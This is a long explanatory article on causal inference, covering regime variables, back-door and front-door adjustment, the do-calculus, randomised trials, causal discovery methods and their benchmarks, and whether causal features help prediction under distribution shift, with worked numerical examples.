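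The method also handles counterfactuals, such as how long a friend's headache would have lasted if she had taken 800 mg of aspirin, given that she took 400 mg and it lasted two hours. The headache's severity is the same in both worlds, so the model uses one variable Z for both. If the worlds also share the noise term ε_Y, the answer is exactly one hour when c = 1. But if ε_Y reflects variation in how much active ingredient a tablet contains, there is no reason to expect the same deviation in a different tablet. The model should then draw a new value, and the answer becomes a range of durations. Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that the standard definition of a counterfactual in a structural causal model requires the worlds to share all the noise. A defender of these models could reply that each tablet should have its own noise term.

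### A variable for the regime

The statistician Philip Dawid has a more compact device, which belongs to the approach he reviewed in *Statistical causality from a decision-theoretic perspective* (2015). Instead of duplicating the variables, he adds a *regime variable* that records whether the system is merely observed or acted upon. For the barometer, call it F and give it three values: "idle" when nobody touches the needle, and "low" or "high" when someone fixes it there. Then

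P(storm | X = low, F = idle) = 0.50

P(storm | X = low, F = low) = 0.18

Setting the needle is now written to the right of the conditioning bar, like any other condition. F doesn't need a probability of its own, because it represents the experimenter's decision and not a chance event.

Causal assumptions become statements about independence from F. The figures 0.50 and 0.18 show that the storm is not independent of F given the reading alone. It therefore matters how the needle got where it is, and we can't read the effect of moving it directly from the records. But the storm is independent of F given both the reading and the pressure. On low-pressure days, for example, storms come 70% of the time whether the instrument or a hand moved the needle.

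In another blog post, *Causal inference*, Gelman similarly calls a causal model a special case of a predictive model, one whose predictions are conditional on someone applying a treatment. This is literally true when the model includes a regime variable. However, F was idle on all 1,000 days in the barometer records. The figure of 0.18 comes from combining those records with the assumption that storms don't depend on F once we know the pressure, and no amount of data collected while F is idle could test that assumption.

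### What the formal results settle

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns distributions over a fixed list of observed variables. It does not refute the claim that probability is enough to express causal information, because the two-world model and the regime variable both add variables to that list.

*Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) defines a formal language for each of Pearl's three layers and shows that each language can express more than the one before. This supports Pearl, since some statements about interventions cannot be translated into statements about the observed variables. But *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (Mossé, Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows how to turn any causal formula into a purely probabilistic one that is consistent exactly when the original is.

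The translation uses events that describe how a case would respond to each intervention. In the walking survey, people fall into four types: those who would sleep well whether or not they walked, those who would sleep badly either way, those who would sleep well only if they walked, and those who would sleep well only if they didn't. The causal quantity P(sleep well | do(walk)) is the share of people who would sleep well either way plus the share who would sleep well only if they walked. This is an ordinary sum of probabilities, although no survey can show which type each person belongs to.

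Mossé and colleagues conclude that checking whether a set of causal statements is consistent is no harder, in the complexity-theory sense, than checking probabilistic ones. A later paper, *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024), shows that this depends on the formal language. If formulas can add up probabilities over all the values of a variable but can't multiply them, the problem becomes harder at each layer. Both results concern how hard it is to reason with causal assumptions that someone has already supplied. Neither means that causal claims follow from observational data.

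### Which notation prevents mistakes

Even if both notations can express the same assumptions, one may make it harder to get them wrong. The best argument for graphs is that adjusting for the wrong variable can make an estimate worse in ways the data don't reveal. A commenter on Gelman's post gave the example of an *instrument*, a variable that affects the treatment but is related to the outcome only through the treatment. The commenter argued that without an explicit graph, an analyst can't distinguish an instrument from a difference between groups that needs adjustment.

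Suppose the survey in the aspirin model didn't record severity, and people with equally bad headaches take different doses only because pharmacies sell tablets of different strengths. Tablet strength is then an instrument. Without adjustment, 10% more aspirin goes with headaches 6% longer. If we adjust for tablet strength by comparing people who bought the same tablets, the figure rises to 8%, because all the remaining variation in dose comes from severity. We get the right answer by comparing people who bought tablets of different strengths. Those whose tablets are 10% stronger take 10% more aspirin at any given severity, and their headaches are 9% shorter.

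The same data would fit a model in which severity does not influence the dose and tablet strength affects headaches directly, perhaps through another ingredient. People with the same tablets would then take different doses for reasons unrelated to their headaches. Adjusting for tablet strength would be correct, and aspirin really would prolong headaches. In a graph, this second model has no arrow from severity to dose but has one from tablet strength to duration. Because the data fit both models, the analyst has to decide which arrows to draw.

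Mlodozeniec and colleagues think that writing out both worlds makes assumptions clearer. Someone who draws a single graph may forget that, when it is used to predict interventions, the graph encodes more than independences, so Markov equivalent graphs are no longer interchangeable. A modeller who writes out both worlds has to state what stays the same between them. Combining a survey with a trial is also straightforward, since both sets of data inform the same parameters. The approach also works for models that are awkward to draw as graphs. In their example, a casino player rolls a die and draws that many cards, so one variable determines how many others exist. This is easy to write as a program that makes random choices.

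They also concede that their method doesn't prevent the mistakes Pearl warns about. Suppose the survey measured prostaglandins, substances that cause pain, after people took the aspirin. A modeller who copied the headache example and made this measurement independent of the assigned dose would remove from the model the main way aspirin works. This is the same mistake as adjusting for skill in Pearl's salary problem, and a modeller can make it in either notation.

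Gelman's best reply to Pearl is that graphs leave out quantities that can matter more than the arrows. He discusses a hypothetical study of whether exercise prevents lung cancer. According to the guidelines he was criticising, controlling for smoking would remove the confounding. But smoking has such a large effect on lung cancer that even small errors in measuring it could hide any effect of exercise, and the graph would be the same whether researchers measured smoking well or badly.

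The approaches also differ when the assumptions are too weak to identify an effect: an identification procedure reports that the data don't determine the answer, while a Bayesian model still gives one. Gradient Institute's *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019), which describes earlier work by Finn Lattimore and David Rohde, presents this softer boundary between possible and impossible questions as an advantage. In the walking survey, a Bayesian who thought every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely, whatever the survey's proportions, would estimate that 65% of people would sleep well if everyone walked. The survey carries no information about q, so this estimate is useful only if the reader knows how much of it came from the prior.

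Both sides argue from examples, and neither offers data on how often analysts make mistakes with each notation.

### Whether causation reduces to probability

Philosophers also ask whether causation is something over and above probability or just a pattern in the probabilities of a suitable set of events. Herrmann, Mohseni, Levinstein and Rushing defend the second view in *A Bayesian reduction of causation*, a 2026 manuscript. In the abstract of a talk on this work, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, Mohseni (2025) disputes the claim that Bareinboim and colleagues proved causal statements irreducible to probabilistic ones, and announces a general reduction of statements about interventions to statements about probability, within the same structural causal models. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, describes the strategy as probabilistic reasoning over an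 enriched set of variables. On that description, it is similar to Dawid's device and compatible with the hierarchy theorem, which keeps the original set of variables.

Mohseni also announces a representation theorem for causal learning in the style of Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti considered someone who thinks that the order of heads and tails in a series of coin tosses makes no difference to its probability. He proved that this person's beliefs about an endless series are the same as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias. The person doesn't need to assume the bias separately, because it follows from a symmetry in their expectations about tosses. A causal counterpart would likewise derive mechanisms from symmetries in what someone expects to see with and without interventions.

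One objection is that the enriched variables presuppose causal concepts. "F = low" has to exclude cases where the experimenter checks the pressure before choosing a needle position, and the conditions on a proper intervention that exclude them are themselves causal. A reductionist can answer that "check the pressure, then choose" is another value of F, with its own probabilities. To make a decision, we need the probability of each outcome under each available option, and we can have those probabilities without calling any option an intervention.

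This answer works for someone who already has the probabilities, but it doesn't explain why records from the idle regime should be any guide to the other regimes. For the barometer, our reason was that moving the needle doesn't change the mechanism for storms. Opponents of reduction can say that this independence of mechanisms is what they mean by causation. The reductionist can treat it as one more expectation, supported by experience with needles and similar objects.

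Pearl's notation has a similar difficulty, because do(X = x) is an operation on a model, and we have to decide which real actions it represents. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that one natural way of deciding is circular. Suppose we count an action as an intervention on the needle only if it changes the needle's mechanism and nothing else in the model. Now take a false model in which the needle causes storms, and which predicts storms on 50% of days if we hold the needle at low. We hold it there and get storms on 18% of days. A defender of the model can say that we must have changed the mechanism for storms too, so we didn't intervene on the needle alone. Under this rule, no experiment could refute a causal model that fits the observational data. To make the model testable, we have to specify which actions count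 as setting the needle without relying on the model's predictions about those actions.

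## Where causal information comes from

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed up the need for causal assumptions in a 1989 slogan, "no causes in, no causes out". Bareinboim and colleagues treat it as an informal statement of one consequence of their hierarchy theorem, which is that associations almost never determine the effects of interventions. Cartwright (1994) nevertheless argues, in *Nature's capacities and their measurement*, that science can measure causal powers if the conditions are suitable. Researchers supply the causal information by assuming a graph, running experiments, or assuming that mechanisms have some property that leaves a trace in observational data.

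### Adjusting for a common cause

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same illness. Half of the cases are severe, and doctors treated 80% of the severe cases but only 20% of the mild ones.

| Severity | Treatment | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | yes | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| mild | no | 400 | 320 | 0.8 |
| severe | yes | 400 | 160 | 0.4 |
| severe | no | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |

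Overall, 250 of the 500 treated patients recovered (0.50), compared with 350 of the 500 untreated patients (0.70). Yet the treated patients did better among both the mild cases and the severe ones. This is *Simpson's reversal*, where an association that holds within every subgroup reverses in the whole population. It arises here because most of the treated patients were severe cases and most of the untreated patients were mild ones.

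To find out which comparison gives the effect of treatment, we need a causal graph. Suppose the hospital recorded severity (Z) on admission, and doctors used it to decide on treatment (X). Severity also affects recovery (Y), so the graph has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. The truncated factorisation removes the factor P(x | z) from the joint distribution. Adding up what remains over the two levels of severity gives

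P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) P(y | x, z)

This is *back-door adjustment*. If everyone received the treatment, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. If nobody did, it would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. The raw comparison is misleading because it weights the same recovery rates by the share of patients at each severity level within each treatment group. For the treated patients, that gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50.

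Now suppose that the numbers are the same but "severity" is the patient's condition a week *after* treatment began, and that nothing else affects both who gets treatment and how they fare. The arrow between X and Z now points from treatment to severity. Treatment has no parents, so intervening on it is the same as observing it:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(y | x, z) = P(y | x)

The raw comparison is now correct, and treatment lowers recovery from 0.70 to 0.50. It leaves 80% of patients in a severe condition instead of 20%, which outweighs its 10-point benefit among patients who end up in the same condition. Adjusting for severity would hide this harm. Whether the table supports giving or withholding the treatment therefore depends on which graph is correct.

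Shpitser and Pearl define a *back-door path* between X and Y as a path that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Paths can follow arrows in either direction, so X ← Z → Y is a back-door path. In general, it is enough to adjust for a set of variables that blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that X affects. Adjusting for a variable blocks a path that runs through it as a common cause or as a step in a chain. A common effect blocks the path unless we adjust for it or for something it affects.

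Adjusting for everything that happened before treatment is therefore not always safe. Imagine that people attend a check-up either because they have good insurance or because they have a worrying symptom. Insurance makes treatment more likely, and the symptom makes recovery less likely. The resulting path is

treatment ← insurance → check-up ← symptom → recovery

The check-up blocks this path as long as we don't condition on it. If we compare only people who attended, those without good insurance mostly have the symptom, so treatment becomes associated with recovery for a reason unrelated to its effect.

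When back-door adjustment fails, it is usually because a common cause went unrecorded. We can't tell this from the records, and without some other assumption we can only bound the effect.

### Using a step between cause and effect

Sometimes we can work around an unrecorded common cause. Suppose the hospital lost its data on severity at admission, but we know that the treatment works only by clearing an infection (M), and that severity doesn't affect whether the infection clears. Laboratory tests show the following:

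| Treatment | Infection cleared | Share of that treatment group | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 75% | 0.55 |
| yes | no | 25% | 0.35 |
| no | yes | 25% | 0.85 |
| no | no | 75% | 0.65 |

The graph is X → M → Y, with severity as a hidden cause of both X and Y. We can find the effect in three steps:

1. **Treatment on infection.** No back-door path from X to M is open, because the only one runs through recovery, which is a common effect. Treatment therefore raises the chance of clearing the infection from 25% to 75%.
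2. **Infection on recovery.** The back-door path M ← X ← severity → Y is open, but adjusting for treatment blocks it. Half of all patients got the treatment, so recovery would be 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.70 if everyone's infection cleared, and 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.50 if nobody's did.
3. **Combining the two.** With treatment, recovery is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.65. Without it, recovery is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.55.

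These are the figures we got by adjusting for severity, although this time we never used it. The method is called *front-door adjustment*, and its formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | m, x′)

where x′ runs over both treatment options. It depends heavily on the assumption that treatment has no other route to recovery. Suppose the drug also has a side effect that lowers the recovery rate by 10 points for everyone who takes it. The benefit and the harm then cancel, so the drug is useless. The recovery rates in the two treated rows would fall to 0.45 and 0.25, and the formula would give 0.60 with treatment and 0.50 without it, which is still a gain of 10 points.

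### What the do-calculus decides

Back-door and front-door adjustment are two of many such formulas. The *do-calculus*, which Pearl introduced in 1995, is a set of three rules for deriving them. In their simplest forms, the rules are:

- **Ignore an observation.** P(y | z, w) = P(y | w) if W blocks every path between Z and Y. Once we know the air pressure, the barometer reading tells us nothing more about the storm.
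- **Replace an intervention with an observation.** P(y | do(z)) = P(y | z) if no back-door path from Z to Y is open. Storms are as frequent when someone forces the pressure low as when it is low naturally.
- **Ignore an intervention.** P(y | do(z)) = P(y) if no chain of arrows leads from Z to Y. Moving the needle doesn't change the chance of a storm.

The full versions of the rules allow for other interventions and observations already in place. The first step of the front-door calculation used the second rule to replace P(m | do(x)) with P(m | x).

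*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2023) describes the calculus as an engine with three inputs: a causal question, a graph and a description of the available data. The aim is to use the rules to rewrite the question in terms of quantities that can be computed from the data. The rules are *complete*, which means that if no sequence of steps achieves this, no other method can compute the answer from the same graph and data. Answering the question then requires better data or stronger assumptions. Algorithms can carry out the whole search, and the paper also describes extensions to non-random samples and to data from several populations.

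If the hospital had recorded neither severity nor infection, the graph would be X → Y with a hidden common cause, and the search would fail. Knowing this could save the hospital from paying for a larger sample that wouldn't help. But the calculus takes the graph as given, so entering the wrong graph for the first hospital table would still produce a formula.

### What experiments settle

An experiment needs much less prior knowledge, because randomising the treatment removes every arrow into it. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, call it remarkable that the difference between the two groups' average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, even though nobody can observe the effect of a treatment on one person. This works because the average of a set of differences equals the difference between the averages. The same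 isn't true of medians, so a trial doesn't reveal the median effect. It also doesn't generally show what share of people the treatment helped.

"Unbiased" means correct on average over many hypothetical repetitions of the trial. In any single trial, one group may by chance contain more people who would have done well anyway. Larger groups make big imbalances less likely, but a few unusual people can still dominate the result. Deaton and Cartwright simulated trials in a population where the average effect was zero but a few people gained a great deal, as might happen with small business loans. A standard significance test should give a false positive about 5% of the time. In their simulations, the rate was 14% with 25 people in each group and 6% with 500.

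An accurate result may still not apply elsewhere. Most treatments work only alongside other conditions, which Deaton and Cartwright call *support factors*. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 20 points in people who take it with food and does nothing for anyone else. A trial in which 75% of participants take it with food will find an effect of 15 points. In a region where only 25% of people do so, the effect will be 5 points. If the trial recorded who took the drug with food, we can correct for this by weighting the effect in each group by that group's share of the new population. The correction assumes that the two places don't differ in anything else that changes the drug's effect.

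Real effects vary at least this much. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of how school attendance changes when governments pay families on condition that their children attend. The estimates range from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38, and all but four are positive. Such payments can't work where there is no school within reach.

Repeating a trial doesn't remove the problem if every repetition shares the same support factors. Deaton and Cartwright borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken who expects food whenever the farmer appears, until the Christmas morning when he wrings her neck. A randomised trial of the farmer's visits before Christmas would have supported her expectation. To foresee the change, she would have needed to know why the farmer was feeding her.

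Knowing the effect of a treatment doesn't always tell us the effect of a policy meant to deliver it. Pearl, in *Is Scientific Knowledge Useful for Policy Analysis?*, considers a cigarette tax in places where other factors, such as concern about diet, influence both tax rates and cancer. Even perfect knowledge of the effect of smoking on cancer wouldn't determine the effect of the tax. One reason is that the people who respond to a policy may not be typical. If smoking gave cancer to 20% of heavy smokers and no light smokers, and the two groups were the same size, quitting would prevent an average of 10 cancers per 100 smokers. But a tax that persuaded only light smokers to quit would prevent none.

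Pearl shows that the problem disappears in a linear model, where we can multiply the effect of the tax on smoking by the effect of smoking on cancer. It also disappears if the policy enforces the treatment without exception and has no side effects on the outcome.

Similarly, a trial's average effect does not determine how an individual patient will respond. Comparing patients of the same age and disease severity gives the average effect for a narrower group, but people within that group may still respond in opposite ways, as in the earlier reversal model.

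### Finding arrows without intervening

*Causal discovery* means estimating the graph itself from data. It can work with observations alone when two independent causes share an effect.

Suppose someone burns the toast on one day in ten and, independently, the smoke alarm's battery is low on one day in ten. If at least one of these happens, the alarm beeps with probability 0.9. Otherwise it stays silent. The dog usually barks when the alarm beeps and seldom barks otherwise. Someone who doesn't know how alarms work could study a long record of these four variables to learn how they are related.

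Burnt toast and a low battery are independent overall, but not on days when the alarm beeps. The toast burned on 53% of those days. If we also learn that the battery was low, the figure drops to 10%, and if the battery was fine, it rises to 100%. A common cause or a chain would produce the opposite pattern, as in the barometer data. The alarm must therefore be a common effect:

toast → alarm ← battery

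We can also use this to find the direction of the remaining arrow. Barking is associated with burnt toast, but the two are independent once we know whether the alarm beeped. If barking set off the alarm, the alarm would be a common effect of toast and barking, and looking only at beeping days would create an association between them. There is none, so the alarm causes the barking. The same argument rules out a hidden common cause of beeping and barking. But burnt toast and beeping could still have a hidden common cause instead of an arrow between them, so many methods assume there are no hidden common causes.

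### Faithfulness

This reasoning treats every independence in the data as a sign of missing arrows. It therefore assumes *faithfulness*, which means that the only independences in the distribution are the ones the graph implies. The lamp that lights when two coin tosses match violates faithfulness if both coins are fair. The lamp is then on half the time whichever way the first coin lands, so any two of the three variables are independent, and the data can't show which one is the common effect. If both coins are biased, the lamp depends statistically on each toss, and the data can identify the lamp as the common effect.

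Effects can also cancel. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, give a set of equations that we can read as a story about medicine. Doctors choose a dose D according to severity S, and the drug reduces the symptoms Y:

D = S + N₁

Y = 2S − D + N₂

Severity and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = S − N₁ + N₂, so the covariance of dose and symptoms is 1 − 1 = 0. If all three random terms follow bell curves, dose and symptoms are independent, even though the drug works. They become dependent once we know the severity, as with burnt toast and the low battery. A discovery method that relies on faithfulness would therefore return a graph in which dose and symptoms both cause severity, missing the drug's effect and reversing the other two arrows.

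Doctors and thermostats adjust what they do to cancel other influences. This weakens one defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation has zero probability if coefficients are random, since it requires a coefficient of exactly 2. Near-cancellation is also a problem, because with a coefficient of 2.02, the correlation between dose and symptoms is about 0.008, far too small to detect in 1,000 patients. Many methods are proven to find the right answer given enough data, but Kugler and colleagues point out that such proofs don't establish how much data is enough, and that stronger guarantees need further assumptions that nobody can test.

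Kugler and colleagues also question why researchers favour faithfulness over a similar assumption about correlations, which says that correlations are zero only where the graph implies it. Neither assumption implies the other. If the noise in the dose example doesn't follow a bell curve, dose and symptoms are uncorrelated but still dependent, so a method that tests for independence avoids the mistake made by a method that looks only at correlations. In other systems, the assumption about correlations holds and faithfulness fails. They conclude that the preference is a matter of convention.

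### Clues in the noise

Independence tests alone can't orient the arrow between two variables, but the shape of the noise sometimes can. Suppose X is the roll of one die and Y is X plus the roll of a second die. The noise in Y is the second roll, which is independent of X. In the other direction, the line that best predicts X from Y is X = Y/2. When Y is 2 or 12, this line gives X exactly, but when Y is 7, X could be anything from 1 to 6. The size of the line's errors therefore depends on Y, so the errors aren't independent noise. If we assume that an effect equals some function of its cause plus independent noise, only X → Y fits.

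If X and the noise both followed bell curves, the unexplained part would have the same spread at every value of Y, and both directions would fit equally well. So these methods need noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, or a relationship that isn't a straight line.

The causal direction comes from the assumption that noise is added. Without it, we could equally well model the total Y as drawn first, with X then picked at random from the rolls that could have produced it. This backward model gives exactly the same joint distribution. When the true noise multiplies the effect, a method that assumes addition may reject both directions or choose the wrong one.

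### Comparing environments

Data from several places or periods can help if mechanisms change one at a time. In the earlier survey, half of the people walked and 80% of walkers slept well, compared with 20% of non-walkers. Suppose a second town has the same two sleep rates, but 80% of its people walk. In the exercise model, where walking affects sleep, only the proportion of walkers has changed. In the energy model, where sleep affects walking, two mechanisms must have changed at once. The proportion of good sleepers has risen from 50% to 68%, and the proportion of good sleepers who walk has risen from 80% to 94%. Someone who expects changes to be few and local will prefer the exercise model. (The same stability across environments also matters for prediction after conditions change.)

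The schedule model, where working hours determine who walks and also affect sleep, also fits both towns. The second town might have more people with regular hours. To rule this out, we would need to know why the towns differ. If the reason is a new park that affects sleep only by getting people to walk, the schedule model predicts that the proportion of good sleepers will stay at 50%, and the data contradict this prediction. The comparison then works much like an experiment, and it relies on what we know about the park.

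### Discovery methods on real data

The simplest test is to decide which of two variables is the cause. The Tübingen benchmark consists of real pairs for which people know the answer, and guessing would get half of them right. *FoundCause* (2026) presents a neural network trained in advance to infer causal graphs. The network was correct for 76.5% of the pairs, compared with 67.6% for the next best method. Under the benchmark's weighted scoring, it got 68.4%, slightly below the 69.8% of an older method designed for pairs.

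Recovering a whole graph is harder. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods using the F1 score, which combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A perfect graph scores 1. On synthetic systems, FoundCause came first with 0.62, while a control method that put the variables in random order and then ran regressions scored 0.28. On 13 real datasets, FoundCause averaged 0.21, and the best average from observations alone was 0.39, from a different pretrained network. On synthetic systems with 30 variables, FoundCause's score rose from 0.43 with 100 samples to 0.64 with 1,000, but more data of the same kind then added little, and the score with 10,000 samples was 0.66.

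Synthetic test data can contain clues to causal order that real data lack. In many simulators, each variable combines variation from its causes with its own noise, so variance tends to increase from causes to effects. A method can then recover much of the causal order by sorting variables by variance, but this clue disappears if we change the units of measurement.

How well a method does also depends on the graphs it is tested on. Kugler and colleagues compared DirectLiNGAM and FLOP on simulated systems of 50 variables. DirectLiNGAM uses the shape of the noise to orient arrows. FLOP aims only to find the Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same independences, and in this test it picked a graph from that class at random. On random graphs, FLOP did better than DirectLiNGAM, even though the simulations satisfied DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. These graphs contained so many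 common effects that FLOP had few arrows left to guess. On chains, which have no common effects, 50 different graphs fit the same independences, and FLOP did worse than DirectLiNGAM.

Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, studied 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. Annotators judged which of 71 types of corporate action directly affect each of 11 items in the companies' accounts. The score was the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen direct pair above one that isn't direct, so guessing gives 0.5. When ranking the possible effects of each action, discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700, while correlation over time scored 0.824. Part of that gap is misleading, because some items respond to most actions. Ranking pairs by how often the same item responded to other actions, without using the companies' data, scored 0.860.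 When ranking the possible causes of each item, correlation scored 0.643 and no discovery method scored above 0.579.

They trace much of the difficulty to features of the data that anyone can measure in advance. A simple test comparing companies that took an action with those that didn't would need about 752 occurrences of the action to detect a small effect (a tenth of a standard deviation) 80% of the time, but 40 of the 71 actions occurred less often than that. A few extreme values dominated several of the accounting items. The annotators' judgements are also a weak point, since all three agreed on only 95 of the 222 pairs they labelled direct.

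Experimental data don't guarantee success either. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tested methods on cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. In noise-free simulations with 10 genes, the two best causal methods scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a variant of F1, compared with 0.80 for a baseline that measures how much each gene's average activity changes when another gene is suppressed. With 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, the baseline did best.

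On real melanoma cells, the baseline again tended to score highest, while the causal methods were unreliable. With all 221 suppressed genes included, no two methods' networks shared more than 4.8% of their arrows. But nobody knows the true network for these cells, so Sprengel and Velten mostly scored how well each network accounted for the changes that followed suppression. That favours the baseline, which measures those changes directly but can't distinguish one gene's direct effect on another from an effect that passes through a third.

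Most tests on real data lack a known correct answer. To get around this, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled laboratory devices, described in *The Causal Chambers*, in which they can set and measure many physical variables. They worked out a causal model of each device and checked it by experiment, so researchers can count a method's errors against a graph that doesn't depend on expert opinion alone.

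## Prediction after conditions change

When clinics in Thailand used a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, local socio-economic conditions affected its accuracy. Schölkopf and colleagues give this as an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it is used on. They argue that causal models can cope with such shifts. Their table comparing kinds of model lists causal models, but not statistical ones, as able to predict under a shift or an intervention. It lists statistical models as able to learn from data, but has only a question mark there for causal models.

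Predicting "under a shift or an intervention" covers two tasks. The first is to predict the effect of a specified change, such as setting a barometer's needle by hand, and the table is right about this task. The second is to predict accurately in a new hospital or a new year, when nobody knows exactly what has changed. (These changes come from outside, not from people's reactions to the predictions.) Causal knowledge helps with the second task only under certain conditions, and in a test on 16 real datasets, models that ignored it did better.

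### Which relationships survive a change

The case for causal models rests on the principle of *independent mechanisms*. Under this principle, changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were (the modularity assumption), and knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. Schölkopf and colleagues add the hypothesis that most shifts come from changes to only a few mechanisms.

Suppose we want to estimate pupils' skill at mathematics (Y) from how much they practise (X) and how many extra lessons their school has assigned them (S). Practice affects skill, and the school assigns lessons according to skill, so the graph is X → Y → S. The lessons haven't started, so they don't affect skill yet. The joint distribution is

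P(X) P(Y | X) P(S | Y)

P(X) changes if pupils elsewhere practise more, and P(S | Y) changes if another school has a different policy on extra lessons. Neither change affects P(Y | X), the mechanism for skill. In general, the distribution of a variable given all its direct causes stays the same when the mechanisms of other variables change.

Other conditional distributions combine several mechanisms. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X, S) is proportional to P(Y | X) × P(S | Y), so a model that uses both features depends on the school's policy. Its predictions can become inaccurate if the policy changes, but not if only the amount of practice changes.

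### A feature that helps until it misleads

To see how much this matters, measure each variable as a deviation from its average, let X have variance 1, and let

Y = X + N_Y

S = sY + N_S

where the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The number s describes the school's policy. At s = 1, the strongest pupils get the most extra lessons. At s = 0, skill makes no difference, and at s = −1, the weakest pupils get the most.

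Suppose we fit a linear regression to data from schools where s = 1. With practice alone, the best prediction of Y is X, with a mean squared error of 1. With both features, the best prediction is (X + S)/2. X and S each differ from Y by independent noise of variance 1, so averaging them halves the error to 0.5.

Now the policy changes, but the model stays the same. Substituting the equations gives

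Y − (X + S)/2 = [(1 − s)X + (2 − s)N_Y − N_S]/2

and the mean squared error is

[(1 − s)² + (2 − s)² + 1]/4 = (s² − 3s + 3)/2

| Policy in the new school | X alone | X and S, learned at s = 1 | X and S, relearned in the new school |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| s = 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| s = 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| s = −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The model with both features does far worse than X alone when the policy reverses, but it does better as long as s stays between about 0.38 and 2.62. At s = 0.5, its error has grown by three quarters but is still lower than the error of X alone, which hasn't changed.

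The last column shows how much worse predictions are when they ignore S. At s = −1, the number of extra lessons is as informative as it was at s = 1, but more lessons now predict a lower Y instead of a higher one. If someone tells us about the new policy, a causal model lets us replace P(S | Y) and work out that the best prediction is now (X − S)/2, with an error of 0.5, before we have any data from the new school. A causal model is most useful here because the joint distribution at s = 1 doesn't show which factor to replace.

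If the mechanism for Y changes, the causal feature loses its advantage. Suppose a better textbook doubles the effect of practice, so that Y = 2X + N_Y, while s stays at 1. The error of X alone rises from 1 to 2, but the error of (X + S)/2 rises only from 0.5 to 0.75, because the school assigns lessons by pupils' actual skill, however they acquired it.

### The worst-case guarantee

Consider any linear prediction aX + bS, and suppose that interventions fix X at some value x and S at some value c. Then Y = x + N_Y, and the mean squared error is

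[(1 − a)x − bc]² + 1

Unless a = 1 and b = 0, some choice of x and c makes this as large as we like. Predicting with X alone keeps it at 1. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give the general result, which they credit to Meinshausen: the predictor that matches the causal mechanism has the lowest worst-case error over all interventions on the features. This requires three conditions:

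- The features include every direct cause of Y, so no hidden variable affects both Y and the features except through them.
- The mechanism for Y, including its noise, is the same in the new conditions.
- The new conditions amount to interventions on the features, which may be of any size.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a stronger claim as a theorem: without causal assumptions, no algorithm can generalise uniformly well to all possible environments. The theorem need not hold for a limited range of environments. For example, if we know that s will stay between 0.5 and 1, predicting with 0.8X + 0.4S gives an error of at most 0.8, which beats the guaranteed error of 1 for X alone. Whether to discard non-causal features therefore depends on how much conditions vary in practice.

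### A test on 16 datasets

Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, such as predicting who has diabetes or who is unemployed. Each dataset divides into *domains*, such as racial groups in the diabetes task. They trained models on some domains, then measured accuracy on those domains and on a held-out one.

They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features by their relation to the target:

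- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- **Arguably causal:** the feature is causal, or it affects the target but the target may also affect it, or its effect is plausible but uncertain.
- **Anti-causal:** the target almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue for.

For diabetes, four of the 25 features were causal: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes have reason to eat better and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. In two tasks with intensive-care records, only five of 7,491 features were causal.

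Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, trying boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shifts on each set of features. Allowing for margins of error, models with all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in the new one. Models with the arguably causal features were also more accurate than those with only the causal features in all 16. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than give the more common answer every time.

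Using only the causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy in the new domain, except in predicting hospital deaths, where the model gave the same answer for everyone. In seven tasks, the loss was significantly larger with the causal features than with all features.

Adding anti-causal features to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them, even though anti-causal features should be the riskiest, since they correspond to S in the schools example. On their own, they predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

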